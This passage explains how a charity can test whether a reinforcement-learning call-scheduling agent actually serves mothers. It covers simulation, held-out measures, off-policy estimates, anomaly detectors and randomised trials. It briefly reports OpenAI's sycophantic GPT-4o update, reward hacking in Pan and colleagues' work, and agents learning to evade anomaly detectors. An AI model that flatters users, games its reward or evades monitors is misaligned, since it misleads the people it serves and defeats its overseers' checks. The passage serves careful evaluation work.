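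A milder problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

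Trials with a small share of users had looked good before the release, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI said it would in future block a release over such concerns even if the trials looked good. This policy could stop the release of a model that flatters everybody, but testers would be less likely to notice one that misbehaves with only 2 per cent of users, unless some of them posed as the kind of person it targets.

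## Testing whether the group is better served

The charity can't use the agent's reward to find out whether people are better served, because training raises the reward whether or not they are. It needs other evidence, some of which it can gather before the agent makes any real calls.

### Simulating the policy group by group

The easiest check is to run the policy many times on a model of the 100 people and count each person's weeks of contact. The charity should break the results down by every characteristic on record, including those left out of the request. Without this breakdown, nobody would have noticed that a request to favour low-income mothers reduced contact among highly educated ones.

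Group averages can also hide differences within a group. If people who share a phone average five weeks of contact out of ten, each person might have had five weeks, or half might have had ten and the rest none. The charity should therefore also count how many people in each group get no calls or no contact at all.

The charity can then change the welfare function and see whose results change. If utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare all select the same policy, the charity doesn't need to debate which one to use. When Verma and colleagues compared versions of their Social Choice Language Model, the utilitarian and egalitarian versions had fairly similar averages for the worse-served of the two prioritised groups. But the two versions often selected very different rewards for individual requests, which a designer who looked only at the averages could miss.

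Simulation can reveal side effects of the reward, but not mistakes in the model of how people respond. Suppose the model assumes that a call keeps a person who shares a phone in contact three times out of ten, but the true figure is seven. Every run of the simulation will then show that calling people with their own phones is best. The charity can repeat the simulation with several plausible figures and note which ones change the call list.

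The figures often come from limited data. For the Kilkari programme, Lalan and colleagues estimated that a home visit raised listening by 16 per cent and an automated reminder by 5 per cent, by comparing women in areas with a campaign to 3,078 women in similar areas without one. But the visit estimate is based on only 148 women who confirmed the visit by phone, and the reminder estimate on 1,519 who answered the call. Women who respond to a campaign may already be more interested in the programme than those who don't, so the true effects could be smaller. Lalan and colleagues used the same data to train their system and to evaluate it in simulation, so any such error would also affect the evaluation.

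### Measures kept out of training

A designer can also score the policy on a measure not used in training. Verma and colleagues did this when they tested their system, which selects a reward by scoring candidates on each part of a request. Rival systems had no access to those scores, so using them to compare the systems would have been unfair. Verma and colleagues instead measured contact among mothers at the extreme of the characteristic named in the request, such as those in the lowest income band. The results were very similar when they included the lowest two or three bands.

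The designer has to score the trained policy itself on the held-out measure, not just check that the proxy and that measure usually rise together. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the proxy and the intended objective had a strong positive correlation.

A held-out measure can reveal that an agent has exploited a quirk of its reward, but only if the measure doesn't have the same quirk. If the helpline's reward counts people who listen for 30 seconds, total minutes of listening would be a poor check, because both come from the phone logs and a phone left playing on a table raises both. A survey of what people remember would be a better test, although it costs more.

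### Estimating results from old records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from records collected under an old one. A common method weights each past case by how much more likely the new policy is to take the action that was taken:

estimated result = average of (chance of the action under the new policy ÷ chance under the old policy) × outcome

Suppose the old policy gave each of 1,000 people who share a phone a 1 per cent chance of a call, and ten of them got one. The new policy would call everybody. Each of the ten has a weight of 100, and the other 990 have a weight of zero. If three of the ten listened, the estimated share who would listen under the new policy is 30 per cent. If five listened, it is 50 per cent, so a difference of two people changes the estimate by 20 percentage points.

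If the old policy had instead given everyone an even chance, about 500 people would have contributed to the estimate, each with a weight of only 2. Off-policy evaluation is therefore reasonably good at catching a policy that would do badly with people the charity has often called. It is weak for people the charity has rarely called, and a charity worried about neglect most needs to know about them. It can't produce an estimate for people the old policy never called, because the formula would divide by zero.

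Longer plans make this worse. If the old policy gave everyone a 50% chance of a call each week, only about one person in 1,024 would have received ten calls in a row, so a plan to call people every week for ten weeks would have almost no matching records. Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation*, note that the variance of these estimates can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For a rule that chooses among a whole group at once, the variance can also grow exponentially with the number of people. Many real rules involve no chance, because they call whoever is at the top of the list.

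The decision-focused version of SAHELI, ARMMAN's call-list system, trains on an estimate of this kind, so a good score on the same estimate isn't independent evidence that the group is better served.

### Comparing a new policy with a trusted one

A designer who can't measure the intended objective could at least look for strange behaviour. Pan and colleagues built Polynomaly to test this idea. It contains 74 policies for their traffic and pandemic simulations, 38 of them problematic. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by its score on the intended objective, and the team left out ambiguous cases.

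The detector doesn't see those scores. It gets a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and works as follows:

1. Run the new policy in the simulation.
2. At regular intervals, compare how likely each policy is to take each action in the current situation.
3. Combine these differences into one score, using either their mean or their range.
4. Treat a high score as a warning.

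The table shows how often each detector gave a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of how much two probability distributions differ.

| Fault in the proxy reward | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
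| Merging traffic, speeds measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. The range worked best for the pandemic and worst for speeds near the merge, so a designer would have to know what was wrong with the reward to choose the right detector. The samples are also small. The first row compares seven problematic policies with three acceptable ones, so each of the 21 pairs changes the result by almost five percentage points.

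These detectors can catch a sudden change of behaviour, like those seen with larger networks in Pan and colleagues' experiments. But they measure how much a policy differs from the trusted policy, not how bad it is. They could flag a much better policy, and they would not flag one that neglects the same people as the trusted policy. They also compare actions one situation at a time, so they may miss small differences that add up.

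Pan and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid triggering the detector, but warn that agents would then learn to evade it, so it would have to be robust to evasion. Laidlaw and colleagues later built a similar comparison into training with their penalty method.

### Two trials of who gets a call

To learn how real people respond, the designer needs a trial that assigns people at random to different policies, because none of these checks shows that. ARMMAN has run several such trials.

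The first trial began in April 2021 and lasted seven weeks. Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 mothers into three arms of almost equal size. In one arm, health workers called the mothers with the highest Whittle index, which estimates how much a call would help. In another, they called mothers in order of enrolment. Both arms received the same number of calls, about 225 a week, enough to reach a fifth of the mothers in each arm by the end. The third arm received no extra calls. Mothers in all three arms kept getting the recorded messages, and the health workers did not know which arm a mother belonged to.

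The researchers measured "engagement drops". Each week they subtracted the number of mothers listening that week from the number listening at the start, and added the result to a running total. A mother who stops listening for four weeks adds four drops. The arm without calls had 1,944 drops. The index prevented 622 of these, and calling in order of enrolment prevented 101.

| Comparison | Reduction in drops | p-value |
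|---|---|---|
| Index against no calls | 32.0% | 0.044 |
| Order of enrolment against no calls | 5.2% | 0.740 |
| Index against order of enrolment | 28.3% | 0.098 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the policies were equally good. The last row matters most to a charity that already makes calls and wants to know whether the index would choose better. Mate and colleagues call that result significant at the 10 per cent level, but it is not significant at the more usual 5 per cent level. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that calls chosen by the index help, and weaker evidence that the index beats a simple list.

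Preventing 622 drops means gaining 622 extra weeks of listening, not keeping 622 more mothers in the programme. That gain was spread among 7,668 mothers over seven weeks and comes to about 0.4 of a week for each call. Some mothers got their call near the end, so the trial had little time to record any benefit to them.

Verma and colleagues describe a second trial, which compared two ways to train the system. It divided 9,000 mothers into three equal arms, two of which received 300 calls a week for six weeks. One of these arms used a system trained for accurate predictions, and the other used decision-focused learning. Compared with no calls, the first system reduced drops by 10 per cent and the second by 31 per cent.

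The decision-focused arm must have prevented 560 drops compared with the arm without calls, which had 1,765 drops, because 31 per cent of 1,765 is about 550. Its advantage over the other called arm, which prevented 181, would then be about 380 drops, not 560 as Verma and colleagues write. They give no p-value for this difference.

Results also varied widely between the two trials. Systems trained for accurate predictions reduced drops by 32 per cent in the first trial and 10 per cent in the second, even though the second involved far more calls per mother. The prediction methods and the mothers both differed, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is luck.

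### Why trials of allocation rules are noisy

Thousands of participants may not be enough for a precise result when the trial tests a rule for allocating a fixed number of calls. In an ordinary drug trial, one patient's treatment doesn't depend on who else is in the trial, so each patient adds a separate piece of evidence. Here, if Asha gets a call, somebody else in her arm does not, and adding one very responsive mother to an arm can change who else gets called. As Mate, Wilder and colleagues explain, the trial tests how a rule performs for a whole group, and each arm provides only one group.

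Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, warn that this dependence violates the assumptions of standard statistical tests. The p-values from the 2021 trial come from an ordinary regression on individual mothers, so they are less reliable than they look.

The other difficulty is that most people receive the same treatment whichever arm they are in. In the 2021 trial, four fifths of the mothers in each arm where calls were made got no call. Their listening still varied by chance, and all of that variation affected the rule's measured result.

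Mate, Wilder and colleagues remove some of this noise by swapping people between arms on paper after the trial has ended:

1. Group together people from both arms who received exactly the same pattern of calls.
2. Keep only those who would have received the same calls in the other arm. For each week, this means checking that their index falls on the same side of the cut-off under both rules.
3. Replace each of these people's results with the average for their group across both arms.
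4. Leave everyone else's results as they are, and add up each arm.

Suppose two rules each have an arm of 100 people, and 80 people in each arm would go without a call under either rule. By luck, 44 of these 80 keep listening in the first arm and 36 in the second. Among the remaining 20 in each arm, 12 listen in the first and 10 in the second. The raw totals are 56 and 46, so the first rule looks much better. After swapping, each arm is credited with 40 of its 80 people, the average of 44 and 36, and the totals are 52 and 50.

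The method doesn't favour either rule, and the researchers prove that it never makes the estimate noisier. They tested it in simulations based on tuberculosis patients in Mumbai, with 1,000 patients in each arm. The table covers the case where each patient could receive help only once. It gives the variance of the estimated difference between two rules, so lower numbers are better. Reweighting is a version of the off-policy method described earlier, adapted to use the random assignment to arms.

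| Share of patients helped | Plain totals | Reweighting | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 49.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 49.9 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| 25% | 49.5 | 78.1 | 19.9 |

Reweighting was the most precise method when both rules helped few patients. When they helped 25 per cent, it was less precise than the plain totals, because the two rules agreed about fewer people and some weights became extreme. Swapping improved precision in every case, and it also works over several rounds, unlike this kind of reweighting. Across all the settings tested, researchers would have had to run between 2 and 13 separate trials to match swapping's precision with plain totals.

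Applying swapping to the 2021 trial raised the estimate of drops prevented by the index from 622 to 815. The new estimate comes from a more reliable, less noisy method, but such a method can still be further from the truth in any one trial, and nobody knows the true figure for this one.

Swapping assumes that people affect each other only by competing for calls. If Asha passes on what she hears to a neighbour in another arm, the neighbour benefits too and the trial understates the effect. Researchers usually deal with these *spillovers* by randomly assigning whole groups, such as villages or school classes. Testing a traffic controller or tax planner would require this kind of trial, because drivers share roads and workers trade with one another. But a city has few separate road networks and a country has only one tax system, so these trials would have very few groups to compare.

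### Did more listening change what mothers did?

ARMMAN wants healthier mothers and babies, but the first two trials measured only listening. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) reported early signs that better listening improved mothers' knowledge of health. A larger later study, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that the earlier one did not establish this statistically.

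The larger study enrolled 34,453 women in three monthly cohorts between October and December 2023. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to a called arm and half to an arm without calls. Decision-focused SAHELI selected women in both arms, but nobody called those selected in the second. The researchers could then compare women who got a call with women who would have got one, excluding the large majority whom the system would never have picked. Listening rose by 3.6 per cent in the called arm and fell by 8.5 per cent in the other.

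Some months later, interviewers asked women 23 questions about health and the programme without knowing which arm each woman was in. They reached 701 women from the called arm and 850 from the other. The researchers then paired women from the two arms who had similar Whittle indices. The table shows the three results they highlight and two others, all from the first two cohorts.

| Survey result | No call | Called | p-value |
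|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Reported a birth weight of 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
| Knew the baby's birth weight | 99.1% | 99.3% | 1.000 |
| Knew that the baby should be fed at night | 98.2% | 96.2% | 0.103 |

The calcium and iron results are encouraging because they concern what women do, not just what they know. The birth-weight result has the lowest p-value but is the hardest to interpret. Dasgupta and colleagues treat it as a sign of knowledge, but a woman got the point only if her baby weighed at least 2.5 kilograms, and nearly everyone in both arms knew their baby's weight. The calls might have led to heavier babies, but women in the two arms reported almost the same use of iron and calcium during pregnancy.

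If the calls had no effect, about one of the 23 questions would still have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and about two would have one below 0.1. A strict correction for this many questions would require a p-value of about 0.002, and none of the results meets that threshold. The night-feeding result is almost as strong as the iron result, but in the undesired direction.

The third cohort showed no statistically significant difference between the arms. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that women in this cohort already listened more, so extra listening taught them less. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the cohort included more than a third of the women enrolled. In their 2026 summary, Verma and colleagues present the improvements without mentioning this cohort.

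The comparison may also favour the calls. The researchers left out women in the called arm who didn't pick up, about 23 per cent of those selected, but they couldn't do the same in the other arm because nobody had phoned those women. If 30 per cent of women who pick up take calcium, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't, then even if calls had no effect, the share taking calcium would be 30 per cent in the called arm and about 25 per cent in the other. The real bias is probably smaller, since everyone in the results had answered the survey call. The researchers could avoid it by surveying everyone selected for a call, as the 2024 study did, although including women who never got a call dilutes the effect.

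Even if the improvements are real, this trial can't show that SAHELI's choice of whom to call caused them. It compared calls chosen by SAHELI with no calls, so calls made from a simple list might have done as well. The main results of all three trials are also averages over each arm, and an average can rise while one group doesn't benefit. Breaking the results down by income or phone ownership would help, but the margin of error for a group that makes up a tenth of an arm is about three times as large as the whole arm's. A trial that can detect an average benefit may therefore be far too small to detect harm to a minority.

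### Watching for change after launch

A trial tests the policy on the people enrolled at the time. The third cohort joined only a month after the second but listened more, even without calls. Such changes over time, called *drift*, can make a system's predictions outdated. A charity can catch drift by comparing predicted and actual listening every month.

The charity should make the same comparison for each group, because the total can stay the same while one group does worse. Suppose the helpline keeps 64 people in contact every week, but the number with their own phones rises from 52 to 56 while the number who share one falls from 12 to 8. One bad week in a group of 20 could be chance, so the charity might wait for several bad weeks before it acts, but not for a year.

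Monitoring, like old records, provides little information about how calls affect people the charity never calls. The charity could give one of its ten weekly calls to a person chosen at random. Over 50 weeks, about ten of these calls would go to people who share a phone, enough to notice if calls helped them far more than assumed in the model. This would reduce the programme's benefit by up to a tenth, and the charity would have to decide whether the information justifies that loss.

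New staff also can't learn from monitoring why the agent has its present reward. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a document that records what a system optimises and why. A companion paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), describes it as a way to connect a reward with the behaviour it produces, and to check that behaviour against what the designers expected. The helpline's report might contain entries like these.

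| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal and proxy | The goal is better health. The reward is one point a week for each person who listens. |
| Known risk | People who share a phone may get few calls, because calls to them succeed less often. |
| Who decided | The programme manager chose an unweighted total. Two health workers wanted a floor for people who share a phone. |
| Warning level | Review the reward if fewer than ten of the 20 people who share a phone are in contact for eight weeks. |
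| Changes | A silent week now scores 0 instead of −1, so that the agent gains nothing when silent people leave. |

Such a report can reveal that a series of small changes has moved a reward away from its original purpose. It also gives outsiders a document to question. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* expresses the hope that standardised reports will eventually support certification of these systems in each field. It lists regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission among the intended readers, and suggests that the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could refer to the reports.

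But the designers write the report themselves, so it can only include risks they have thought of and are willing to admit. An outside reader would still need the data to find out whether people who share a phone are getting any calls.
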